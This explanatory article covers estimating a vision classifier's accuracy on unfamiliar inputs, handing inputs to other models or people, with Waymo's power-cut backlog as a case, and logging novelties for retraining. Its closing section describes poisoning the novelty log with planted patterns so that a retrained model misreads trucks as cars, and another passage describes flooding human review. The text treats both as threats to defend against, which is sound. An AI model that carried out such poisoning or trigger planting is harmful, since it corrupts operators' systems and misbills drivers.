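In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten estimation methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they compared the models' ranking by estimated accuracy with their ranking by true accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated. They called a method effective if its correlation exceeded 0.7.

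| Dataset | What changes | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 of 10 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.970 | 0.932 | 9 of 10 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 of 10 |
| TerraInc | Camera location | 0.370 | 0.422 | 0 of 10 |
| CheXpert | Patient group | 0.052 | −0.530 | 1 of 10 |

The two wildlife collections most resemble the case of a toll operator's new camera, and none of the ten methods was effective on either. ATC and agreement were still among the four best methods overall.

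A rank correlation is more useful for choosing between models than for judging one. If three models have true accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent and a method estimates 60, 50 and 40, the correlation is perfect even though every estimate is 30 points too low. ODP-Bench therefore doesn't show how far off an accuracy estimate for a single toll model would be.

Yu and colleagues attribute many of the failures to shortcuts, which are features that often accompany a class in the training data but don't define it. In a collection of celebrity portraits, networks learned that blond hair usually belongs to women, and then confidently classified blond men as not blond. A toll network might learn that trucks use the right-hand lane. If roadworks move the trucks to the left, it could misclassify them with high confidence, and other networks trained on the same pictures could make the same mistake. *Accuracy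 on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement was higher than accuracy when the data contained such shortcuts, so an estimate based on agreement would be too high.

The line relating accuracy on familiar images to accuracy on new ones can even slope downwards, so that models that do better on familiar images do worse on new ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this.

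*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some datasets in which models' accuracy on familiar and new inputs seemed to rise together contained subsets in which new accuracy fell as familiar accuracy rose. At one new wildlife camera location, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.89 over all images but −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000, or 16 percent. This subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the remaining images tended to resemble the training data, such as centred bobcats in daylight. On chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on 55,000 of about 71,000 images.

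The researchers used labels to search for these subsets, which makes a striking result easier to find. But they checked the subsets on models not used in the search, and random subsets kept their positive correlation. At the toll lane, a more accurate network could do better on a new camera's pictures overall but worse on those taken at night. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and argues that the upward line is an artifact of benchmarks that lack harmful changes in shortcuts. The line is real where researchers have measured it, but these results make it risky to assume for an unlabelled group.

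*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the model's answers with those of a large outside model, measures how well the original model agrees with the combination, and reports substantial improvements over earlier methods. An outside model with different training is less likely to share the toll network's gaps, though it may not recognize last week's car either. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most research has relied on strong assumptions about where a change comes from, and it considers changes in the population and in data quality together. A new toll camera on another road may bring both a different mix of vehicles and blurrier pictures.

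The share of pictures that an OOD detector flags cannot replace these estimates. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports experiments with radar images in which the detector flagged most of one dataset, although classification accuracy remained high. On another dataset, the model with the most flagged images was also the most accurate.

### Why no method works for every shift

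Suppose that a simple network separates cars from vans by height, calling every tall vehicle a van and every low one a car. The operator tests it on 1,000 labelled pictures. A new camera then delivers 1,000 unlabelled pictures, of which 840 show tall vehicles and 160 show low ones. At least three explanations fit:

| Pictures | Tall | Low | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 450 vans, 150 cars | 50 vans, 350 cars | 80% |
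| New: the camera triggers more often for tall vehicles | 630 vans, 210 cars | 20 vans, 140 cars | 77% |
| New: the road has more vans | 810 vans, 30 cars | 90 vans, 70 cars | 88% |
| New: the road leads to a ski resort, and most cars carry roof boxes | 840 cars | 160 cars | 16% |

The network receives the same 840 tall and 160 low vehicles in all three new cases. Any method that uses only this information produces the same estimate each time, so it can be right in at most one case.

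Garg and colleagues proved more generally that determining an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new images requires an assumption that fixes those images' labels, even for someone who knows everything about the familiar images and their labels and the complete distribution of the new images. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the same obstacle in the theory of learning under shift, where guarantees depend on a quantity that expresses how the familiar and new tasks relate and that generally cannot be estimated without labels from the new data.

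Two common assumptions restore an estimate. Under covariate shift, the probability of each label for a given input stays the same, and every kind of new input must also occur among the familiar ones. The engineer then gives each familiar picture x a weight:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_familiar(x)

In the example, tall vehicles have a weight of 840/600 = 1.4, and low ones have a weight of 160/400 = 0.4. The network was right about 450 tall and 350 low familiar vehicles, so the estimate is 450 × 1.4 + 350 × 0.4 = 770 correct answers in 1,000. This estimate matches the first explanation.

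Under label shift, the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before. In the familiar data, 90 percent of vans and 30 percent of cars are tall, so the share v of vans among the new pictures must satisfy:

0.9v + 0.3(1 − v) = 0.84

This gives v = 0.9. The weights are then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for vans and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for cars, so the estimate is 450 × 1.8 + 350 × 0.2 = 880 correct answers, as in the second explanation. The unlabelled pictures do not show which assumption is right.

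Neither assumption helps on the road to the ski resort. This is an appearance shift, so the label for the complete picture has not changed. But this network uses only height, and height no longer predicts the label as it did in the familiar data. Weighting the complete pictures doesn't help either, because none of the familiar ones contain roof boxes.

ATC also assumes that confident errors and unconfident correct answers keep cancelling out. Garg and colleagues proved that this holds in a simple model with one reliable feature and one shortcut, however much the shortcut's reliability changes. If the reliable feature's range narrows instead, ATC overestimates accuracy.

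A clerk can easily tell the three explanations apart, but only by using knowledge of vans and roof boxes that was not in the network's familiar data. An outside model may provide similar knowledge, but the operator then has to assume that the model is right about the new group.

### Pretrained models and undisclosed training data

These methods also assume that somebody knows which images are familiar to the model, but developers of large pretrained vision models do not always disclose their training data. If such a model is right about the newly released car, it may have generalised from other cars or been trained on press photographs of that car.

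High accuracy could come from having similar images in the training collection or from learning features that carry over to other vehicles. Broad training probably helps in both ways. A direct test would be to remove every image that resembles the test images from the training collection, retrain the model and compare the results. A toll operator cannot do this because it requires access to the collection and a lot of computing power. Dates offer weaker evidence. A car unveiled after the developer stopped collecting images cannot be in the data, but a predecessor with nearly the same body can.

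The reason a vision system recognises a new car model matters for predicting how it will handle the next one, though it hardly matters to an operator who only wants to bill that one model correctly. If the system recognised five new cars because their photographs were in its training data, that success is little evidence of how it will handle a sixth that appeared later. Published scores on "unfamiliar" images have the same weakness if the developer's training data included those images or close copies.

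Without the training data, nobody can tell whether an image is OOD for the model. The operator can still check whether it belongs to a toll class and whether it differs from the toll pictures that people have already checked. Those checked pictures are enough to run ATC, which needs labelled pictures with a known error rate but not the training set. However, a group that is new to the operator may still resemble the model's training data, so a good result does not show that the model handles truly new inputs well.

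Pretraining also affects the estimates. In a test by Yu and colleagues on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ATC ranked models better when they had started from CLIP than from ordinary labelled training, while agreement worked best with models that had started from labelled training. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* cites earlier findings that different forms of pretraining give vision models different lines, so an engineer who fits one line to a mix of such models may find that it suits none of them.

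### Checking a small labelled sample

At the toll lane, labelling is quick enough to make most of this unnecessary. A clerk who spends ten seconds per picture can check 50 in about eight minutes. If the model's true accuracy on the new car is 85 percent, an estimate from 50 randomly drawn pictures will be off by about 4 percentage points on average. That is less than ATC's average gap on new varieties in any of the four BREEDS benchmarks, and checking a random sample requires no assumption about the type of shift. Estimates without labels are more useful when labelling requires a pathologist, for example, or when an operator has hundreds of groups and must decide which to check first.

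The clerk may find no errors at all. This does not prove that the error rate is zero, but it limits how high the rate can plausibly be. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent, randomly drawn pictures contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Pictures without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Time at 60 pictures a day |
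|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Less than 1 day |
| 100 | 3.0% | Less than 2 days |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5 days |

A single error in 299 pictures raises the bound to about 1.6 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 percent despite one error, the clerk would need 473 pictures, or eight days of traffic. The operator should choose the sample size in advance, because someone who starts again after every error will eventually get a clean sample even from a poor model.

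A good model can also fail this test. A model with a true error rate of 0.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of making no errors on 299 pictures. One or two errors therefore don't prove that the rate exceeds 1 percent, and the operator may just need more pictures.

The calculation assumes that the pictures are independent. Many of the 60 daily pictures may show the same commuters, and the model may read a particular car the same way every time. In the extreme case, 299 pictures of 20 cars give no more information than 20 pictures, and the upper bound is 14 percent instead of 1 percent. The clerk can avoid most of this problem by checking only one picture of each car, though collecting 299 pictures will then take longer.

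### Snow and other cameras

The bound applies only to the conditions from which the operator drew the sample. Five dry days in September contain no information about the same car under snow. Suppose that the error rate is at most 1 percent in dry weather, and that one in ten of next winter's pictures of this car will show snow. If the model misread every one of those, the overall error rate could reach:

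0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

A larger dry-weather sample would reduce only the first term. Even with no dry-weather errors, the total could still be 10 percent. The model may do much better in snow, but the only way to find out is to test it on pictures with snow.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports how often OOD detectors accept unfamiliar images as familiar. The best detector for each set accepted about 1 percent of a set of plant photographs and 48 percent of a set drawn from other ImageNet classes. The rate typically varied by 2 points or less across random samples of 655 images from the same set. The choice of images therefore mattered far more than sampling error, which is all that the study's confidence intervals cover.

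Another camera raises the same problem, because it may have a different angle, lens or infrared lamp. If the operator wants a separate 1 percent bound for each of two cameras in dry weather, rain and snow, the clerk needs six clean samples, or 1,794 pictures in total. At 60 pictures a day, that is 30 days of traffic, even if all six combinations were equally common. Updating the network invalidates all six bounds, because they apply only to the version that was tested.

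## Handing the input to another process

If the operator has no good estimate of the model's accuracy on a picture, such as one of a new car in its first snow, the system can pass the picture on. The OWASP AI Exchange calls this triggering another use case, but does not list the possibilities. At the toll lane they could include the following, with illustrative times:

| Where the picture goes | Time | What it must receive | How it can go wrong on a new input |
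|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist model, such as one trained on snow | Under a second | A picture from its own speciality | It assigns a toll class to everything, including a tractor |
| A larger vision-language model | Half a second to half a minute | The picture, a question and the permitted answers | It gives a plausible but wrong name |
| A clerk | 30 seconds, plus the wait | Several frames, the axle count and a "no class fits" option | The clerk guesses, or accepts the model's suggestion |
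| Back to the camera for a better image | A fraction of a second | A vehicle that is still in view | The next frame shows the same snow |
| A safe mode, such as opening the barrier and billing later | None | Only the signal to start | It is harmless for one vehicle but costly for thousands |
| A separate task, such as listing vehicles that the tariff lacks | Days or weeks | The original picture, the place and the time | Most entries turn out to be ordinary vehicles |

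The system can try several of these options in turn. It might first take another frame. If that frame is no clearer, it could pass it to a vision-language model, then send a clerk only the pictures that remain doubtful.

A specialist can be much better than a general classifier within its speciality, but the system first has to choose the right specialist. *Cost-Aware Vision-Language Model Arbitration for Fabric Structure Recognition* (2026) describes a two-stage system that uses a taxonomy of fabrics to sort photographs of cloth into 14 classes. The system was 3.49 percentage points more accurate than a single network overall, and 17.6 points more accurate on four difficult fabrics.

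Another image may help if the problem is glare or blur, but it won't help if the object itself, such as a tractor, is unfamiliar. The system also has to request the image while the vehicle is still in view.

If a wildlife camera photographs an animal that fits none of its classes, the picture might show a species new to science, though most such pictures will probably show known animals in poor light or odd positions. To find out, a zoologist would need the original file, the place and time it was taken, and eventually physical evidence such as a specimen. This could take months, but the daily animal count doesn't need to wait for the result, so the investigation can run alongside another response.

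### Vision-language models as a second opinion

A vision-language model can give an answer that the toll classifier cannot, such as "a farm tractor pulling a trailer". In recent tests, it was fast enough for some uses, but its accuracy varied a lot.

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that monitors the road alongside a car's main driving software and calls for a fail-safe response when it detects something abnormal. The model, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1-7B, at first needed about 25 seconds per frame. The researchers reduced this to about half a second by storing its weights with fewer bits and using a faster method for part of the computation. They argue that half a second is enough because unusual situations develop over seconds.

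The accuracy results are less encouraging. On still images of damaged and undamaged roads, a version compressed with NF4 was usually right when it raised an alarm (83 percent precision), but it missed more than half of the damaged roads (47 percent recall). On video, NF4 compression cut recall to 10.6 percent. The half-second figure comes from a different compression method, so an operator can't assume that the fast version has the same accuracy as the NF4 version.

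In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) gave a vision-language model a narrower task. When a fast detector on an autonomous vessel raises an alert, the software draws numbered paths on the camera image, after checking that each one stays on water. The model picks a path or tells the vessel to hold its position, and a human can override it at any time. On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds kept most of the scene understanding of slower ones. The models' choices matched human judgement better than choices made by rules based only on geometry, and kept the vessel farther from fires.

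Forty scenes are too few to measure rare failures, but the design limits the damage from a wrong interpretation, because every available path has passed the water check. A toll operator could similarly let the model choose only among "a toll class fits", "no toll class fits" and "unclear", and have a clerk set the toll in the last two cases.

Handing an input to a larger model can replace a good answer with a worse one. In the fabric test, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, with no training on the task, identified 32.7 percent of the images correctly, compared with 93.94 percent for the two-stage specialist. Adding further layers to the specialist, including a vision-language model as arbiter, raised its accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. The specialist had trained on the kinds of images in the test, so the results don't show how either model would handle a new fabric. Qwen2.5-VL,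 on which Cosmos-Reason1-7B is also built, dates from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

A second model should be more accurate than the first on the pictures that the system would hand over, whatever its score on a public benchmark. Among the checked toll pictures with the highest OOD scores, the toll model was right on 54 percent of those where its confidence was below 90 percent, so a second model would have to beat 54 percent on those same pictures.

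The fabric study also shows why it is hard to choose which pictures to hand over. First-stage confidence was at least 0.70 for 54.3 percent of the specialist's remaining errors, so a rule that handed over only pictures below that level would have missed those errors.

Computing costs depend on how often the first model passes a picture on. *Gatekeeper* (2025) gives the example of a small model that needs 20 percent of the computing power of a large one. If every picture goes through the small model first and a share r then goes to the large one, the cost relative to using only the large model is:

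cost = 0.2 + r

When the usual 5.4 percent of the toll camera's pictures are flagged, the cost is about 0.25 times that of sending every picture straight to the large model. If snow raised the share to 40 percent, the cost would be 0.60 times as much. Above 80 percent, sending everything straight to the large model would be cheaper.

### What a human reviewer needs

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) suggested that when a detector raises an alarm, a system could switch off autonomous operation and request human help, with a warning about possible manipulation.

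Sending a picture to a person takes much less time than the person needs to understand a scene they have not been watching. Waymo's driverless taxis send questions to remote assistance agents, and its *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments with highly automated inland vessels in which people could need more than 20 seconds to take control, even in simplified scenarios. They also cite a study in which people performed worse when supervising three vessels than one.

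People also make mistakes. A 2026 account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a driverless car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and asked a remote agent whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

All seven driverless-vehicle companies questioned by US Senator Edward J. Markey said their systems would ignore dangerous advice, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office. The report identifies the car as a Waymo and argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' claim. In this case, the car's software was evidently not a sufficient check on the agent's answer. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their agents step in, so outsiders can't calculate how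 often such advice is wrong.

If the form on the toll clerk's screen offers only the five toll classes, the clerk has to put the tractor in one of them, as the classifier did. The form should also let the clerk answer that no class fits or that the picture is unclear. Showing the model's answer first saves time, but a hurried clerk may confirm it without checking.

### When novelties arrive together

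The ten seconds per picture assumed earlier allowed for a glance at one image. Suppose that comparing several frames with the axle count takes 30 seconds, and that heavy snow raises the day's flags to 40,000:

| | Ordinary day | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged pictures | 5,378 | 40,000 |
| Review time | 45 hours | 333 hours |
| Clerks needed on eight-hour shifts | 6 | 42 |

Six clerks can check 5,760 pictures a day, 382 more than are usually flagged. If flags occurred independently and traffic stayed constant, the daily number would typically vary by about 70, and six clerks would almost always be enough.

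But unfamiliar inputs often share a cause. Snow falls on every vehicle, a replacement camera changes every picture, and a popular new car appears on many roads in the same month. After one day of heavy snow, the six clerks would have 34,240 pictures left over. With room for only 382 extra pictures a day, they would need about 90 days to clear the backlog, even without more snow.

A second model is better suited to such a surge, because an operator can usually add computers faster than trained clerks. At half a second per picture, one machine could process the 40,000 pictures in less than six hours. At ten seconds it would need about 111 hours, so the operator would need at least five machines to finish within a day. The clerks would then see only the pictures that the second model could not resolve. However, snow may also lower the second model's confidence, in which case most of the pictures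 would still reach the clerks.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the resulting delays added to congestion.

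In a more detailed account to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that some traffic signals were out by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and agents took longer to reply, so some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. By the commission's definition, they had 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. After over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that not all the stops happened at dark signals, since heavy traffic and other drivers' behaviour caused some.

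KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure almost certainly counts stops rather than cars, because The Voice of San Francisco cites a Waymo spokesperson who said that just over 800 cars had entered the area.

The harm reached people who had nothing to do with the cars' requests. The SFCTA reports that stalled vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The backlog also made it harder for city staff to reach the people who could clear the road. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold.

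Waymo's normal staffing relies on cars requesting help only occasionally. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. These figures are not from the evening of the power cut, but they show the scale. If, hypothetically, each request took an agent 30 seconds, each car could make one about every 21 minutes. A taxi driving through a blacked-out district may reach another dark signal within a minute or two.

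Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, who saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The 7,000 crossings support this view, because the cars could usually handle a dark signal. But the software sent a separate request for each signal, which helped turn one power cut into many requests.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), the company can now also tell the fleet that a region has lost power, so cars do not need to send a request at each dark signal. One human decision can then replace thousands, which is a better remedy than keeping enough staff to handle the largest surge in requests.

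It also means that a single mistake can affect every car in the region. During the power cut, police directed traffic at some intersections, and a car that treated those intersections as ordinary four-way stops would have been wrong. Cars still need to request help with a dark signal when something else about the scene is unusual.

### Eye screening in Thailand

An older case shows that handovers can be burdensome even without a sudden surge. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues at Google, 2020) describes a field study of a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Nurses in Thai clinics took the photographs, often in rooms they could not darken properly. The system rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images, or 21 percent, as too poor to grade.

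Refusing to grade a blurred image is reasonable, because a patient wrongly given the all-clear could lose their sight. This fallback protected the system's accuracy, but patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Some nurses were frustrated because they could see no sign of disease in photographs the system had rejected.

Screening in Thailand continued, and *Real-Time Diabetic Retinopathy Screening by Deep Learning in a Multisite National Screening Programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reported 94.7 percent accuracy for the system at nine primary care sites. Retina specialists also checked every image as a safety measure. This form of handover is demanding, but its workload is predictable because it depends on the number of patients rather than on how many images look unfamiliar. The study excluded patients whose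 eyes the staff could not photograph, so its accuracy figure does not cover the hardest cases.

### Provoking handovers on purpose

An attacker can also try to cause so many handovers that the service stops. This is easier than making the model give a particular wrong answer, because the input only has to look strange. At the toll lane, 40 vehicles with odd patterns, each passing ten times a day, would produce 400 extra flags a day, enough to use up the six clerks' spare time. A translucent film over one lens could produce thousands.

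The attacker may also want a backlog. If the system uses the model's answer to set the bill for any picture the clerks cannot review, the haulier with the printed pattern benefits from a full queue.

Prioritizing requests reduces the damage. The clerks could first check pictures in which the axle count contradicts the model's answer, and leave ordinary-looking cars under snow until last. The order matters even more when vehicles can block one another. A commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so clearing the street could require moving particular cars first instead of answering requests in order of arrival.

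Queue limits stop one source from taking all the capacity. OWASP recommends limiting use per actor and in total, though it allows exceptions where a limit would block a safety-critical function. The toll operator could send clerks at most three pictures per number plate per day, and a fixed number per lane. A limit per plate won't stop an attacker who uses many vehicles or copied plates, and a limit per lane also affects other drivers in the attacker's lane. The operator therefore has to decide what happens to pictures above the limit.

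Those pictures need a fallback that is safe without human involvement. At the toll lane, the system can open the barrier, keep the picture and send the bill later. This delays the operator's income, but it doesn't hold up traffic or let the haulier pay the car toll. The delay needs a limit, though, because having 34,240 bills still unsent after a month would be a problem.

A vehicle on the road has fewer harmless options. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they cannot reach an agent in time, although the report notes that this assumes the car can do so without help. Stopping in place, which is safe for a vessel in open water, is unsafe for a car in an intersection. In San Francisco, the cars that waited for an answer were following a cautious rule, but they blocked the road by waiting.

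## Logging new inputs and using them later

The system can log an unfamiliar picture whether it hands the picture over or acts on the model's answer, but logging alone does not affect the current decision. If the operator only logs the newly released car, the toll system still has to bill the driver, and it will normally use the model's answer to set the charge. Logging helps later, when someone can find the picture, establish what it showed, correct the bill and improve the model.

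### What a novelty log contains

An ordinary toll log might hold the time, the number plate and the amount charged. That is enough to send a bill, but not to find out why the model took a van for a truck. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests recording the input, the preprocessing steps, the detection signals that the input triggered, the model version and the output. aai-institute's *Record keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's AI Act, also lists the expected output and any changes that users make. A record for the new car could look like this (all values are invented):

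| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Picture | File 88213 and its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file |
| Embedding | The 2,048 features that the network computed |
| Place and time | Lane 3, camera 0417, 9 September, 14:02 |
| Versions | Model 4.2, detector 1.3, threshold set 11 |
| OOD score | 61 (threshold 48) |
| Model's answer | Car 93%, van 5%, other classes 2% |
| Context | Dry, daylight, two axles, "car" in all ten frames |
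| Reason for logging | Flagged; chance of selection 100% |
| Action | Charged the car toll |
| True label (added 12 September) | Car, new variety of a known class, checked by clerk 7 |

The score of 61 means little without the version numbers, because a new network computes different features and therefore different scores. OWASP also recommends logging changes to the system, such as the release of a new model or detector. If the number of flags doubles on the day of an update, the update is a more likely cause than a sudden increase in new vehicles.

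An embedding takes much less space than a picture. At four bytes per number, 2,048 features fill about 8 kilobytes, so the operator could store the embeddings of all 100,000 daily pictures in less than a gigabyte. An engineer who first hears of the new car in October could search September's embeddings for similar vehicles that the detector did not flag. But a clerk can't label an embedding, and an engineer can't recompute it with a newer network without the original picture. An embedding also omits any details the network discards, which may include the difference between a tractor and a truck.

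The outcome and the context are as important to log as the input. To explain how its cars behaved in the San Francisco power cut, Waymo needed a record of how each long stop ended. In the Thai eye clinics, recording the lighting might have helped to show why the system rejected so many photographs.

Drivers may dispute their bills, so the operator must also be able to show that nobody has changed the record. OWASP describes a signed receipt that covers the input, the output and the model version together. An independent service supplies the time, so even someone who holds the signing key can't backdate a record.

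### What a log of flagged pictures misses

A log that contains only flagged pictures omits every error that the detector missed. In the toll camera's invented day, the model misreads 1 percent of ordinary pictures and 20 percent of harmless novelties. Suppose these rates are the same for flagged and unflagged pictures. Leaving out the five attacks, the day's errors are then:

| | Ordinary pictures | Novelties | Errors |
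|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,975 | 400 | 130 |
| Not flagged | 94,520 | 100 | 965 |

The log would contain only 12 percent of the errors. Flagged pictures are probably harder than average, so the real share may be higher, but the operator could not tell how much higher from the flags alone. An error rate calculated from the flagged pictures would also be misleading, at 2.4 percent instead of 1.1 percent. The operator could not calculate that the detector catches 80 percent of novelties, because the 100 it misses would not be in the log.

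Retraining on such a log can leave the same gap in the training data. If the detector flags tractors with trailers as unfamiliar but classifies tractors without trailers as ordinary trucks, the engineers will collect only images of tractors with trailers.

A random sample of unflagged pictures corrects this. If the system draws 500 of the 94,620 each day, a clerk who spends ten seconds on each needs about 83 minutes. Each sampled picture stands for about 189 others like it. More generally, if pᵢ is the chance that the system selects picture i for checking, the estimated number of errors in all traffic is a sum over the errors that the clerks find:

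estimated errors = Σ 1/pᵢ

If clerks check every flagged picture, each error among them counts once, while each error in the random sample counts about 189 times. One day's sample would contain only about five errors, too few for a useful estimate. After 30 days it would contain about 153 errors and 16 missed novelties. The operator could then estimate the daily number of unflagged errors to within about 8 percent and the number of missed novelties to within about 25 percent.

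The sample is much worse at finding rare vehicles. If three unflagged tractors pass each day, it will include one about every two months. The operator can search for such cases more directly, for example by checking drivers' complaints and pictures in which the axle count disagrees with the model's output. These pictures are useful for training. But a picture found through a complaint has no known chance of selection, so the operator should leave it out of the estimate. The record therefore needs a field for why each picture was logged.

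### From the log to a new model

A month of flags comes to about 161,000 pictures, and labelling them all at ten seconds each would take 448 hours. Engineers can reduce the work by going through the log in stages:

1. **Select.** They take flagged and randomly sampled pictures, and leave out those that may still be attacks.
2. **Remove duplicates.** They keep one picture of each vehicle in each kind of weather, along with a count of how often it passed.
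3. **Group.** They put pictures with similar embeddings together.
4. **Label.** A clerk checks a random 20 pictures from each group. For 200 groups, this takes about 11 hours. If the labels in a group disagree, the engineers split it or the clerk checks every picture.
5. **Classify the novelty.** Someone decides whether each group is a new variety of a known class or a new class.
6. **Change the system.** The engineers retrain the model, and change the list of classes if necessary.
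7. **Test.** They compare the new version with the old one before release.

Removing duplicates stops a few commuters from dominating the training data, but it also changes how often each kind of input appears, so engineers should estimate error rates first. The duplicate counts remain useful for setting priorities, because a van that passes 50 times a day deserves attention before one that passes once a month.

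Grouping can hide a new class if the embeddings come from the toll network. Tractors could end up in a group of trucks, much like the dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' experiment. Embeddings from a different network, or the make and model in the vehicle register, may separate the tractors from the trucks.

For labelling, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), an earlier edition of its guidance, that reviewers of flagged behaviour should decide whether the interaction was malicious and whether the system's response was correct. These judgements correspond to the two conditions in OWASP's passage on novelty detection. The NCSC adds that reviewers need a good understanding of the system's requirements, which for a toll clerk means knowing the tariff as well as recognising vehicles.

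The clerk can label the new car as a car, but can't decide alone how to label tractors. If the toll authority rules that tractors pay the truck toll, "heavy truck" becomes the right answer and tractors become a new variety of a known class. If it creates a tractor toll, the engineers have to add a sixth output to the network and a sixth price to the billing software. They also have to search the old training data for tractors labelled as trucks, or the network will learn from contradictory examples. Tractors still need a handover until there are enough pictures. At five tractors a day, collecting 300 pictures takes two months.

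Retraining can damage what the model already does well. The current edition of NCSC's *Machine learning principles* warns that a model may "forget" correct behaviour, and advises operators to treat a retrained model as a new one. Mixing the logged pictures with the old training data reduces this risk. Suppose retraining removes 30 daily errors on the new car but raises the error rate on ordinary traffic from 1 percent to 1.05 percent. That adds about 50 errors a day, so the system makes about 20 more errors a day overall.

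A separate test set would need to be very large to reveal such a small change. The NCSC suggests running several models in parallel before release, which allows a test that needs fewer labels. When the old and new versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. If they disagree on 300 pictures a day, a clerk can label all of them in 50 minutes and count how often each version is right. The test pictures should show different vehicles from the training pictures, since a model may have memorized a particular car. The engineers also have to set a new OOD threshold for the new network.

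### Planted novelties

Anyone who drives through the toll lane can add pictures to the log. ETSI (2025), a European standard on AI security, defines data poisoning as an attack that introduces malicious data into training datasets to compromise a system's performance or behaviour. A novelty log makes poisoning easier because it selects unusual pictures, which an attacker can produce on purpose.

Suppose the haulier puts the same orange pattern on 20 ordinary cars. The detector flags them, a clerk correctly labels them as cars, and the engineers add them to the training data. The retrained network may learn that the orange pattern indicates a car. The haulier then puts the pattern on the trucks. Checking the labels won't reveal this attack, because every label is right.

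If each car passes twice a day for 30 days, the haulier contributes 1,200 pictures. That is only 0.04 percent of the month's traffic but about 9 percent of the novelties in the log. With a limit of one picture per vehicle, the haulier contributes 20 pictures, or 0.3 percent of the logged novelties if the genuine ones come from 6,000 vehicles. The limit makes the attack harder, but 20 pictures might still do harm.

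An attack can also work even if nobody retrains the classifier. The NCSC's 2022 edition counts any use of operational data that affects a model's behaviour as continual learning, and gives the example of adding a data point to a nearest-neighbour algorithm. A nearest-neighbour OOD detector can be changed in the same way. If engineers add the logged cars to its stored familiar pictures, it may stop flagging vehicles with the orange pattern that same day.

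Several checks help, and each has gaps:

| Check | What it can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance: match each picture to a camera, a time and a road-sensor reading | Pictures that someone inserted through the data link | Real vehicles with a planted pattern |
| Limit per source | Many pictures of a few vehicles | Copied plates or a large fleet |
| Human labels | Wrong labels from the model or from drivers' complaints | Planted pictures with correct labels |
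| Test with the pattern pasted onto trucks | A network that has learned to read the pattern as "car" | A pattern that nobody noticed |
| Rollback to the previous version | Damage that appears after release | Wrong bills sent before then |

The pasting test would also catch shortcuts that no attacker planted. If a courier's logo appears only on vans in the log, the network may learn to associate the logo with vans and misclassify the company's cars as vans.

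In its current principles, the NCSC tells operators to ask whether new data comes from trusted users or whether anyone can provide it. Anyone can provide data at a toll lane, so operators should wait before adding a group of unfamiliar inputs to the training data if it comes from only a few vehicles. The NCSC also suggests alerts that prompt human checks when a model's metrics diverge from those of an earlier version.

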